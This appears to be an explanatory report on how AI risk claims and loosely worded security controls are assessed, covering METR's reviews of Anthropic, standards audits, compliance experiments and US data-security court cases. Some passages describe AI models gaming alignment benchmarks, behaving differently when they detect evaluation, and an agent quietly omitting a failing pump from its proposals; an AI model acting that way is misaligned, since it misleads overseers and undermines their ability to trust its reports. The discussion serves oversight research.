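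These judgements may look inconsistent, but they fit together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. Suppose also that Anthropic's methods would lead it to report a low risk 95% of the time if the risk really were low, and 70% of the time if it were high. After Anthropic reports a low risk, the chance that it is high becomes

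(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 16%

The broad claim that the risk is low is still probably true, but the report is very weak evidence for it because it hardly changed the odds. If the methods would miss a high risk only 10% of the time, the same report would bring the chance that the risk is high below 3%.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That conclusion may not hold for the next model, even if every safeguard stays the same. Anthropic warns in its list of limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. By contrast, a spending limit on the water company's agent would still work if the company replaced the underlying model, unless the new model found a way around the limit.

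Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. In the terms of SP 800-53A, they examined a document but did not interview anyone or test anything. They still had access to more than the public did, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

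Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says it made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but didn't alter any conclusion. But the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors confirm that the people who manage AI systems do not influence or control independent assessments of them. A right of veto is hard to reconcile with that rule, even if unused.

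METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risk that AI might automate AI research and lead to catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) did not think that an earlier Anthropic report adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was "very low". METR published both its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An assessor can therefore accept a developer's overall conclusion and still doubt whether the developer has correctly applied its own threshold for taking more care.

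METR had much better access for its November assessment, which was much more thorough than the fairly thin October review. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. But outsiders could read only part of the November assessment, whereas they could read all of the October review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, in order to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

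Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access. But Mother Jones notes that this access still depends on company policy and that the arrangement falls far short of the independence standards for bank examiners.

### Assessing a system when nobody can list the risks

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. She thinks assessors should spend less effort checking these claims and more producing evidence. They would form their own hypotheses about what might go wrong, look for creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then draw their own conclusions and judge whether the assessors had done good work.

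This is quite different from SP 800-53A, where the assessor starts with statements NIST has already written. It is probably a better way to look for unforeseen risks, because the assessor can investigate something the developer never mentioned. Like a list of attacks, however, it is limited to what somebody thinks of to test. Once developers know about a test, they may also train models to do well on it. Cotra herself says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game existing alignment benchmarks.

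Developers face the same difficulty when they test their own models. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI accepts that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. It therefore combines fixed tests for known failures with observation of models in real use, and it has AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour. A model may also notice that it is being tested and act differently. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the evaluation respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models but less useful for predicting how often a given model would misbehave.

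A test of permissions mostly avoids this problem, because a firewall blocks an unapproved connection whether or not the model suspects a test. When nobody can list the risks, an assessor should probably first list what the system can reach, then estimate how much damage it could do through each permission before somebody stopped it. If the water company's agent can spend at most $1,000 a day and a person checks its orders every three days, then whatever the reason, it can waste about $3,000 before anyone notices.

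Such a limit is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it, as the flaws in OpenAI's permitted connections showed. Some harms also don't require any permission that a company would think to limit. For example, an agent could leave a failing pump off its list of proposals, and the spending limit would not prevent this. For such harms, an assessor has to rely on evidence about the agent's behaviour, and needs to know how likely the developer's methods are to detect a problem.

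The water company could test this by secretly adding 50 false forecasts to the agent's data and counting how many the supervisor catches. If the supervisor catches only five, the company has little basis for claiming that it would notice bad proposals. Catching 45 would be much stronger evidence, but only for mistakes similar to the planted ones.

An assessor looking for something nobody has described also needs records that the developer did not select as relevant. Anthropic sincerely tried to find every incident in its first search of its transcripts, but it missed one that later came to light because the company was preparing material for someone else to read.

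## What studies have measured about vague wording

A company that tests its own supervisor with false forecasts learns little about whether vague standards make organisations less secure in general. Researchers have studied that question by reading standards line by line for passages that could leave a fully compliant organisation insecure, and by running experiments on how people follow general and specific instructions. Most of the findings are unfavourable to vague wording, but none of these studies measured whether it lets more attacks succeed.

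### An audit of three AI frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) audits three documents about AI. One is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, voluntary guidance from January 2023. The other two, both from 2020, are the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a checklist organisations use to assess themselves, and a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The audit method comes from *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020), which audited ordinary security standards.

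Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers reviewed the AI documents line by line, each working alone at first. They logged a "security concern" wherever an organisation following the text as written could expose data or allow unauthorised access. They discarded any concern they could not all agree on, which left a published total of 136.

The researchers measured the readers' consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. It was 0.88 for NIST's framework, 0.84 for the ICO toolkit and 0.90 for ALTAI, and 0.8 or more usually counts as reliable. The readers flagged largely the same passages, but this doesn't show that the passages are dangerous, since five experienced people could all overestimate the harm done by a word like "appropriate".

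The researchers gave each concern one of four root causes.

| Root cause | NIST | ICO | ALTAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-defined process (instructions needed for security are missing) | 32 | 9 | 19 | 60 |
| Ambiguous specification (readers could interpret the text differently) | 20 | 8 | 5 | 33 |
| Data vulnerability (the text could lead to a data breach) | 16 | 11 | 4 | 31 |
| Unenforceable control (nobody could enforce it as written) | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
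| **All concerns** | **78** | **30** | **28** | **136** |

(One summary table in the paper swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI. The figures here follow the detailed results.)

Ambiguous specifications account for 24% of the concerns and under-defined processes for another 44%, so about two thirds come from loose wording or missing detail. Ambiguous specifications include both vague phrases and phrases that can be read in two ways. Madhavan and colleagues cite as examples the ICO's call for "appropriate" technical measures against bias and NIST's undefined "acceptable limits".

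The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. The researchers classed NIST's "regular tracking" as unenforceable because it gives no frequency, and ALTAI's "state-of-the-art" data protection as a data vulnerability because it has no clear definition. Both would fit equally well under ambiguous specification. The 24% figure is therefore imprecise and probably understates vagueness.

Four outside experts then reviewed a selection of the concerns, weighted towards the most serious. The researchers accepted a concern if at least three experts agreed, and they excluded 12 at this stage. Ten of those 12 came from NIST's framework and ALTAI, and the experts thought competent specialists could deal with them without clearer instructions. This modestly supports the defenders of loose wording, because it suggests that a vague instruction does less harm when the reader already knows the job.

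The experts also changed the researchers' minds about the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer. The researchers had thought this advice too vague to enforce, but a firm can document each consultation and an assessor can check the record. As with the Cloud Security Alliance's control on agents, however, the record would prove only that a consultation took place.

### How a concern gets its score

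The researchers rated each concern's probability from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and its severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). Three of the paper's formulas use these ratings.

Risk score = probability × severity

Risk Severity Index = sum of all risk scores / number of concerns

Root-cause score = sum of risk scores for one root cause / sum of all risk scores

Stevens and colleagues rated the vague phrase "significant change" in a tax standard as a likely risk (4) of moderate severity (2). If NIST's similarly vague phrase "acceptable limits" received the same rating, its risk score would be 4 × 2 = 8 out of a possible 20.

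NIST's framework has a Risk Severity Index of 10.54, compared with 10.10 for the ICO toolkit and 9.21 for ALTAI. NIST's 78 concerns total about 822 points (10.54 × 78), so one ambiguous specification that scores 8 adds about 0.01 (8/822) to the framework's root-cause score for ambiguous specifications. If all 20 of NIST's ambiguous specifications scored 8, they would total 160 points, and the root-cause score would be about 0.19.

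These numbers depend heavily on the rater. Someone who thought the damage would be critical (3) would score the same phrase 12, and someone who expected trouble only occasionally (3) would score it 6. The first score is twice the second, though the two raters differ by one step on each scale.

The risk level of this concern is unsettled because a likely concern of moderate severity is high-risk under the rule that Madhavan and colleagues state alongside their formulas, but medium-risk under the risk matrix in the *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* appendix.

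### What the indices measure

The paper reports that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks "unaddressed", compared with 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the ICO toolkit. Each figure, called the Compliance-Security Gap Percentage, is the share of concerns that the researchers rated high or extremely high. The researchers did not check whether any organisation had addressed these concerns.

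The percentages also don't match the published ratings. The researchers rated 49 of NIST's 78 concerns high or extremely high, 17 of ALTAI's 28 and 19 of the ICO's 30. That gives 63%, 61% and 63%, so the large difference between NIST and the ICO disappears. The conflict between the rule and the matrix could explain the mismatch. If five of NIST's concerns, four of ALTAI's and five of the ICO's were likely and moderate, counting them as high would produce exactly the published percentages.

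Another table gives NIST and the ICO a root-cause score of 0.25 each and ALTAI a score of 0.33. Each figure is the average of a document's root-cause scores, which always add up to 1, so the average has to be 0.25 with four causes and 0.33 with three. ALTAI had only three causes because none of its controls were unenforceable. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* instead treats ALTAI's higher figure as a sign that its weaknesses are concentrated in under-defined processes.

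The Attack Vector Potential Index is supposed to measure how exposed a document leaves its users to attack. For each root cause, one multiplies its share of the concerns by its root-cause score, and then adds up the results. If every concern had the same risk score, the two shares would be equal and the index would depend only on the counts. For ALTAI, it would be

(19² + 5² + 4²) / 28² ≈ 0.51

The published figure for ALTAI is 0.51. The same shortcut gives 0.29 for NIST and 0.30 for the ICO, which also match the published figures. In practice, the index therefore measures how concentrated the concerns are in one category. A document with a single trivial concern would score 1, the worst possible result, even if no attacker could exploit that concern.

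The paper later gives different figures for the same quantities. ALTAI's root-cause score becomes 8.50, although the score is a share and can't exceed 1, and NIST's gap becomes 56.41%. Weak measures are common in this field. *A Novel Model for Vulnerability Analysis through Enhanced Directed Graphs* (2021) repeats a finding from earlier research that hardly any security metric has solid theory or evidence behind it. The AI audit's counts and quoted phrases are still useful, but its indices are best ignored.

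### Frameworks that were not written for security

None of the three documents is a security standard. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that the ICO and the EU wrote theirs to protect rights and promote trustworthy AI, and they do not say the documents fail at those aims. They audited the documents because, they say, many organisations use such frameworks as security guides anyway. This is plausible, because general guidance does get used to judge whether an organisation's security is adequate. Choi (2025), in *NISTs Software UnStandards*, describes a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they implement suitable controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

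The audit does not compare breach rates either. It illustrates each root cause with real incidents, but several of those incidents happened before the documents were written. For example, it pairs the ambiguities in NIST's 2023 framework with a 2017 leak at the internet company Cloudflare, and those in the ICO toolkit with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages in 2016. Unclear instructions inside those companies may have contributed to the incidents, but the wording of the later documents could not have.

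The audit also dates from a period when guidance was changing quickly. NIST added a companion profile on generative AI to its framework in July 2024, two months after the audit ended. Its draft Cyber AI Profile and AI overlays, which deal with security directly, came later. The newer documents are probably missing less detail, though the overlay for predictive AI still refers to "significant" changes. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still listed creating AI security standards as work to be done and called for specifications that organisations can measure.

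### The earlier audit of tax, card and power-grid standards

The standards that Stevens and colleagues audited were a better subject for study, because organisations face penalties for breaking them. IRS Publication 1075 protects federal tax information, PCI DSS protects credit card data, and CIP 007-6 covers the computer systems that run the North American power grid. The researchers worked from October 2017 to September 2018 and assumed that an organisation follows each standard exactly as written and does nothing more.

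All four of the study's outside experts had first-hand experience of auditors using such documents as checklists, which supports this assumption even though it may seem unfair to the drafters. NIST has insisted that nobody should use the documents that way.

Six researchers read the tax standard independently, and smaller groups read the other two. Their agreement was slightly lower than in the AI audit, with alphas of 0.815 for tax, 0.797 for cards and 0.801 for the grid.

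| Standard | Controls | Issues | Ambiguous | Under-defined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax information | 309 | 81 | 14 | 27 |
| Credit cards | 851 | 46 | 10 | 29 |
| Power grid | 79 | 21 | 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | **1,239** | **148** | **24** | **76** |

Ambiguous and under-defined passages made up 100 of the 148 issues, or 68%, the same share as in the AI audit. This is some evidence against the critics' explanation that loose wording in AI documents mainly reflects ignorance of AI. If it did, loose wording should cause a much larger share of the problems there than in standards about passwords, patches and backups. The comparison is rough, since it covers only the kinds of passages flagged and not how common they are in the text. Ambiguity alone also made up a somewhat larger share of the issues in the AI documents, at 24% against 16%.

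Both audits may undercount ambiguity. In the tax standard audit, the researchers dropped four issues because they disagreed about how to interpret ambiguous passages. Requiring unanimity tends to exclude the passages that readers interpret most differently. In the grid standard audit, seven issues involved terms like "when feasible" and "unnecessary", but the researchers classed none of them as ambiguous.

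The experts assessed 49 of the issues. They confirmed 36, meaning they had seen the problem or its consequences themselves, called ten plausible, and rejected three. They confirmed 17 of 20 issues in the tax standard and 18 of 20 in the card standard, but only one of nine in the grid standards. The grid expert had helped write those standards, so he may have been inclined to defend them, but he also knew that other documents in the same series filled some of the gaps.

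The experts' ratings also differed from the researchers'. The researchers thought the tax and grid issues were more likely to cause trouble than the experts did, while the card expert thought the issues in his standard were more severe than the researchers had. Such differences between raters make the two audits harder to compare. The AI researchers rated 63% of their concerns high or extremely high, while Stevens and colleagues rated only 19% of theirs that high. The AI frameworks may be much more dangerous, or the AI researchers may have rated more harshly.

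The individual findings show how vague wording can weaken security. The tax standard requires a review of access policies every three years or after a "significant change", but it doesn't define "significant", so a reviewer who wants to avoid the work can decide that no change was significant. It also doesn't say who must do the review, so a recruiter with no security training could do it and the organisation would still comply.

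The card standard requires organisations to fix the weaknesses found in a penetration test, in which hired testers attack a system, but it sets no deadline. An assessor told the researchers that organisations often delay the repairs and then assign one or two people full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. A firm inspected once a year could therefore leave a known weakness unfixed for about eleven months.

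Some exact requirements did no better than vague ones. The tax standard required people to change their passwords at fixed intervals, which encourages them to write the new ones down near their desks. Stevens and colleagues point out that this forced organisations to make a worse decision than they might have made on their own. The grid standard requires 90 days of logs, but skilled attackers can go unnoticed in a network for years.

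The case most relevant to unforeseen risks is a rule in the card standard that limits how CGI scripts, an old way of running programs on a website, may access cardholder data. The rule's exact wording stopped covering the danger when developers moved to other technology. Stevens and colleagues classified the problem as ambiguous specification, but the rule was too narrow rather than ambiguous. They recommended replacing "CGI scripts" with "applications", which is broader and just as easy to check.

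The researchers also recommended that standards name the person responsible for each task and set either a fixed interval for it or a deadline after a triggering event. Nearly half of the issues in the tax standard came from a section the IRS had copied from older versions of NIST's catalogue, which NIST was already revising to remove ambiguity. But in the 2020 revision, NIST stopped specifying who or what must satisfy each control, which is nearly the opposite of what the researchers wanted.

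### Experiments with general and specific instructions

An audit finds passages that people could misread or exploit. Experiments can show whether people actually behave differently when instructions are vague.

In *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017) asked participants to edit a document. The experiment had eight conditions, which varied whether the instructions were general or detailed, whether they mentioned good faith, and whether participants expected a review of their work. Because people could make many kinds of edits, the researchers could measure compliance (whether participants did what the instructions asked) separately from performance (how well they edited).

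Boussalis and colleagues' main finding was that participants performed better with specific instructions than with a vague legal standard. They limit this finding to tasks like editing, where people need information and guidance. They had expected a more complicated pattern, in which detailed instructions would improve compliance but harm performance when combined with monitoring, and would work better when combined with an appeal to good faith.

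Securing an AI agent is probably such a task for most firms, so the result favours detailed guidance. But the experimenters knew what good editing looked like when they wrote the detailed instructions, and people drafting controls for an unforeseen risk lack the equivalent knowledge. A closer test would give people a detailed list of errors to correct and a text containing a serious error that isn't on the list.

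An earlier paper, *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008), used experiments to compare legal rules with legal standards. The two had similar effects on compliance when participants had no information about social norms, but different effects when participants had that information. Firms that apply a security control usually have some idea of what their competitors do, so an experiment that tests wording in isolation may not predict how those firms will behave.

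A larger and more recent experiment, reported in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* (Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema, 2023), supports the worry that people exploit uncertainty. It recruited 1,620 Americans, with about 200 in each of eight conditions. On a computer, participants moved a circle past a traffic light to a finish line. They began with 20 points, worth £1, and lost one point per second. The rule was to wait for the green light, but breaking it carried no penalty.

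In the unambiguous version, the light went straight from red to green after 12 seconds, and 58% of participants waited for green. In the ambiguous version, it turned yellow after nine seconds and green after 12, and 39% waited for green. The share who went on red didn't change, so the whole drop came from people who moved while the light was yellow. They gained about three points, or 15 pence.

Other people's behaviour also affected compliance. In the unambiguous version, compliance fell from 58% to 47% among participants who saw somebody else go immediately on red, and to 39% among those who saw somebody wait and then go early. Seeing somebody obey the rule raised it only slightly, to 64%. Combining the yellow light with seeing somebody go early lowered compliance no further than either did alone, so one excuse was apparently enough for many people.

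In a second study with 1,606 other participants, Molleman and colleagues found that people disapproved less of bending the rule when the situation was ambiguous. Colleagues at a firm may similarly not complain when an engineer skips a review after an arguably insignificant change.

Before the experiment, Molleman and colleagues thought ambiguity might equally make people more cautious, which is the effect defenders of vague controls count on. The experiment is not a fair test of their argument because it had no penalties. A firm that risks a large fine has much more reason to be careful than someone playing for 15 pence.

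The study also tested an exact rule rather than a vague one. The rule was "Wait until the traffic light turns green," and a yellow light plainly isn't green. The uncertainty came from an unfamiliar situation, since American traffic lights don't turn yellow between red and green. Exact wording may therefore protect less than it seems to when something unexpected happens, because people may treat the surprise as an excuse even though the words still apply.

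None of these three experiments involved AI requirements or security professionals. They also tested individuals, whereas in an organisation one person may interpret a control, another may pay for it and a third may carry it out.

### The missing comparison

No study seems to have compared how often a new kind of attack succeeds against organisations under broad wording and under exact wording, although the dispute over loose controls is largely about this. The audits count passages that look dangerous, and the experiments measure whether people follow instructions. No study has estimated the two error rates in the earlier cost model for an attack that the drafters had not described.

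Data on real breaches would be the most convincing evidence, but a study would need many organisations. If a new attack succeeded against 20% of organisations with an exact list of threats and 10% of those with a broader control, researchers would need about 200 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the success rates were 2% and 1%, they would need about 2,300 in each group.

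A study of how wording affects breaches would also need regulators to assign the wording at random, which they rarely do. Comparing breaches before and after a standard changes is easier, but a revision usually alters many requirements at once, and attackers change their methods in the meantime.

A simulation would be more practical. Researchers could give 600 security engineers the same fictional company with an AI agent and randomly divide them into three groups. The first group would get a list of named attacks to defend against, the second a broad duty to prevent harmful behaviour by the agent, and the third an exact rule that blocks every unapproved connection. Without the third group, researchers couldn't separate the effect of exact wording from the effect of naming the attacks. They would then test each system against several of the listed attacks and one that none of the engineers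 had heard of.

The broad duty might take longer to help, so the researchers could publish a description of the attack halfway through, let the engineers change their systems, and attack again. If the engineers with the broad duty failed as often as those with the list in the first attack but much less often in the second, the broad wording would have helped them adapt to the attack but not anticipate it.

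## What happens when a loosely worded control is enforced

A simulation could show whether broad wording keeps attackers out, but not whether a regulator could penalise a firm that ignored it. American courts have considered that question in ordinary data-security cases, where regulators tried to enforce wording about as loose as that in the new AI standards. Federal appeals courts let a broad duty stand in one case, struck down a vague order in another, and threw out a fine in a third because the underlying rule required so little. Each court's rulings are binding only in its own region, so the three decisions do not form a single national doctrine.

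### Wyndham and the duty not to be unfair

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. Congress left "unfair" open on purpose. A Senate committee working on the original 1914 law decided against listing the unfair practices because, even if the law named twenty, "it would be quite possible to invent others". Since 2005 the FTC has used the law against companies that failed to protect customers' data, a use the 1914 Congress did not foresee.

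One of them was Wyndham Worldwide, a hotel company. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment card details from more than 619,000 people, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. According to the FTC, Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points in its network, let hotels store card details in readable text, and allowed one hotel's system to use "micros" as both the user name and the password. Wyndham argued that holding it liable would violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment, because the FTC had never told it which security measures the law required.

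The Third Circuit disagreed in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), relying on a test that Congress added in 1994. The FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The judges called this test "far from precise", but thought companies could tell from it that they should weigh how likely and how large the harm would be at a given level of security against what better security would cost. A company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair, and it is "not entitled to such precision as would eliminate all close calls".

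Wyndham was a clear case. The Third Circuit noted that the FTC accused the company of having no firewall at all at critical points and no encryption for certain customer files, rather than weak firewalls or weak encryption. After the second break-in, if not before, Wyndham should have realised that a court might find its security inadequate.

The court also counted nonbinding advice against Wyndham. In 2007 the FTC had published a guidebook that recommended encryption, firewalls and strong passwords but did not say the law required them. It had also published complaints against other companies, including one whose allegations closely matched those against Wyndham. The court thought both could have helped Wyndham see the risk. It conceded that it may be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to have studied complaints against other companies. When the judges asked whether the FTC had ever told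 the public to study them, its lawyers could not give an example.

Two features of the case limit what it proves. The appeal came at an early stage, so the court took the FTC's allegations as true and never decided whether Wyndham had broken the law. Wyndham also insisted that no FTC interpretation deserved the court's deference, and the judges replied that it was therefore entitled only to notice of what the statute meant. If the FTC had been relying on its own interpretation, Wyndham might have been able to demand "ascertainable certainty" about it, a much stricter test.

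### LabMD and the order to be reasonable

LabMD was a medical laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Around 2005, someone violated company policy by installing LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer. Other LimeWire users could access the manager's documents folder, which contained a 1,718-page file with personal information about 9,300 people. A security firm found the file in 2008, tried to sell LabMD its services, and later arranged for the FTC to receive a copy.

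The FTC decided in 2016 that LabMD's security was unreasonable and therefore unfair. It ordered the company to set up and maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards "appropriate to" its size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. The order was to last at least twenty years.

In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice, but they still struck down the FTC's order because they thought no court could enforce it. If the FTC accused LabMD of violating the order by leaving out some security measure, LabMD could call an expert to testify that a reasonable programme doesn't need it, and the FTC could call an equally qualified expert to testify that it does. The FTC would lose, because it has to prove a violation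 by clear and convincing evidence and nothing in the order shows which expert is right.

If the court sided with the FTC, it would in effect be adding requirement x to the order after the alleged violation. The FTC could then return to court over y, and later z, until the court was running LabMD's business on the FTC's instructions. The penalties made this worse, because in 2018 a company could owe up to $41,484 for each violation of an order, or for each day of a continuing violation, about $15 million if it lasted a year.

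The Eleventh Circuit also described an order it would probably have accepted. If the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, it could have ordered LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. That wording is broad, since it covers every unauthorised program, including those not yet written, but compliance is still easy to check. However, the order would not have stopped employees from emailing patients' information to their personal accounts, which was another problem in the FTC's complaint.

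### M.D. Anderson and "a mechanism"

The M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas lost patients' data three times in 2012 and 2013. A thief took a faculty member's laptop, and a trainee and a visiting researcher each lost a USB drive. None of the devices was encrypted, and together they held records on roughly 35,000 people. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) fined the centre $4,348,000 under the regulations that implement HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health records.

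HHS based part of the fine on a rule that requires health organisations to "implement a mechanism to encrypt and decrypt" electronic health information. M.D. Anderson required staff to encrypt confidential data on portable devices, gave them a tool for doing so, and trained them to use it. It also encrypted its emails. HHS pointed out that none of this had protected the three lost devices.

In *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021), the Fifth Circuit ruled that the centre had complied with the regulation because it had "a mechanism" for encryption. The regulation did not specify how well the mechanism had to work or how strictly the organisation had to enforce it. The court reasoned that if every unencrypted drive proved a violation, a hospital that spent millions of dollars encrypting a million USB drives but missed three would also have broken the rule.

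HHS's reading was very strict and the court's was very lenient. A rule requiring reasonable steps to encrypt all portable devices would have fallen between them, but HHS had not written that rule. The phrase "a mechanism" is broad, since almost any encryption tool counts, but it is not especially vague. Once a court decides that one tool is enough, the test of compliance is clear, but an organisation can pass it and still leave a great deal of data exposed.

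The encryption rule was only one of the Fifth Circuit's four grounds for rejecting the fine, so a better-worded rule would not have changed the outcome. The court also found that HHS had misread a disclosure rule, exceeded the legal limit on penalties, and failed to explain why it had not fined another hospital, Cedars-Sinai, after a burglar took an unencrypted laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients.

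### Why the duty survived and the order did not

| | Wyndham | LabMD | M.D. Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wording** | No "unfair" practices | A "reasonably designed" security programme | "A mechanism" to encrypt |
| **Where it appeared** | Statute | Order against one company | Regulation |
| **What the government wanted** | Permission to continue its lawsuit | A binding order for twenty years or more | A $4.3 million fine |
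| **Outcome** | Government won | Government lost | Government lost |

It may seem odd that a court can apply "unfair" but not "reasonably designed", because juries routinely decide whether people took reasonable care, often after hearing experts disagree. The LabMD judges thought the FTC had taken its idea of unfairness from negligence law, which depends on that same judgement.

A broad duty and an order differ mostly in timing. The duty comes first, and the agency must then say what the company did wrong, the company can respond, and someone decides whether its conduct fell short. An order comes at the end, when the agency has studied the company's security for years and should be able to say what has to change. After an investigation, a complaint and a hearing, the FTC ordered LabMD to make its security reasonable, which repeated the original duty.

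When the FTC establishes through a case that a practice is unfair, it usually orders the company to stop, and daily penalties follow if the company disobeys. This is close to H. L. A. Hart's suggestion that penalties for breaking a very general requirement should wait until a specialist body has specified what it means. The LabMD order, however, exposed the company to penalties without first specifying what the requirement meant.

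A broad duty can be enforced against the first company harmed by an unforeseen kind of attack, if a court finds that the company's precautions were inadequate. But a specific order will mostly address that company's failures, and the next attack may be different.

M.D. Anderson's case shows that a regulator cannot count on a court to read a loose rule in its favour. HHS argued that it would struggle to enforce the disclosure rule if it had to prove that someone outside the centre had received the data. The judges answered that this difficulty might justify writing a different rule, but not reading the existing rule as if HHS had already changed it.

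### What the regulators changed

Lawyers expected the LabMD ruling to affect many other companies, because the FTC had used similar wording in its settlements for years. Boshell wrote in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of “Reasonable Security”* that the ruling called existing settlement orders into question. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) thought it would limit the FTC's power to impose a comprehensive programme without naming specific measures.

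The FTC's 2019 data security orders named specific safeguards. Andrew Smith, who then ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, described the change in a January 2020 blog post, *New and improved FTC data security orders*, and gave the LabMD ruling as one of the reasons. The orders still required a comprehensive security programme, but they added safeguards aimed at the problems in each complaint, such as yearly staff training, access controls, encryption and a system for installing software updates. Outside assessors also had to identify the evidence for their conclusions, and a senior officer had to certify compliance every year. Experts could still disagree about whether a company's access controls were good enough, but they had little room to disagree about whether it had trained its staff that year.

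HHS has taken much longer. In January 2025 it proposed a major revision of its security regulations, the *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). HHS's summary page, *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*, lists court decisions that affect enforcement among the matters addressed. The M.D. Anderson ruling was plainly one of them, since HHS cited it to justify new definitions of "deploy" and "implement", according to CHIME's *Cheat Sheet*. HHS feared that some organisations thought they had implemented a safeguard once they had written a policy about it. The *HIPAA Security Proposed Rule Cheat Sheet* (2025) lists the growing risk that AI poses to health records among the other reasons for the proposal.

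The proposed duties are much more specific than "a mechanism". Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027* reports that organisations would have to scan for vulnerabilities at least every six months, and do a penetration test and an audit at least every twelve. They would also have to keep an inventory of their technology and a map of their network. An organisation can now avoid some requirements, including encryption, by explaining why they are not reasonable and appropriate for it. The proposal would make all of these requirements mandatory.

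None of this is law yet. HHS received about 4,700 comments, and in December 2025 more than 100 hospital systems, provider organisations and industry associations asked it to withdraw the proposal because of the cost and the short deadlines. According to TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates*, Paula Stannard, who heads the responsible office, said in March 2026 that she had not decided which parts to keep, if any. She defended the proposal's core principles as good practice, but she also thought the existing rule's flexibility fitted the White House's new cyber strategy, which warns against reducing security to "a costly checklist".

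Almost six years after HHS lost the case, the rule still requires only "a mechanism". HHS had planned to finish revising it in May 2026, but Mondaq reports that the government now classes the revision as a "long-term action" and expects a decision in July 2027. The new HIPAA rules that HHS issued on 16 November 2026 concern privacy and patients' access to their records. National Law Review's *HHS Issues Long-Awaited HIPAA Privacy Rule Updates to Enhance Coordination of Care* (2026) still forecast the security changes for 2027.

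### Too much care or too little

Most companies never end up in court, so a loose duty mainly affects what they do beforehand. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Richard Craswell and John Calfee, 1986) showed that uncertainty about what a court will demand can lead people to take either more or less care than they should.

Extra care makes it less likely that a court will find a company at fault, so it can make sense for a company to spend more on care than the harm alone would justify. But a court may also fail to find a careless company at fault, which lowers the expected cost of being careless.

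Suppose a company is deciding how much to spend on securing an AI agent. If a court finds the company's precautions inadequate, the company pays for all the harm. Otherwise it pays nothing. All figures are invented and in thousands of dollars.

| | Low care | Moderate care | High care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of precautions | 0 | 100 | 180 |
| Expected harm | 400 | 200 | 140 |
| **Total cost to everyone** | **400** | **300** | **320** |
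| Company's cost if the law clearly requires moderate care | 400 | 100 | 180 |
| Company's cost if the chance of liability is 100%, 50% or 0% | 400 | 200 | 180 |
| Company's cost if the chance of liability is 35%, 30% or 25% | 140 | 160 | 215 |

Moderate care is best for society as a whole, and a clear law leads the company to choose it. In the next row, the company knows it will lose in court if it takes low care and win if it takes high care, but with moderate care it could win or lose. Moderate care would therefore cost it 200 on average, made up of 100 for precautions and half of the 200 in harm. High care costs it only 180, so the company chooses high care and spends more on precautions than it should.

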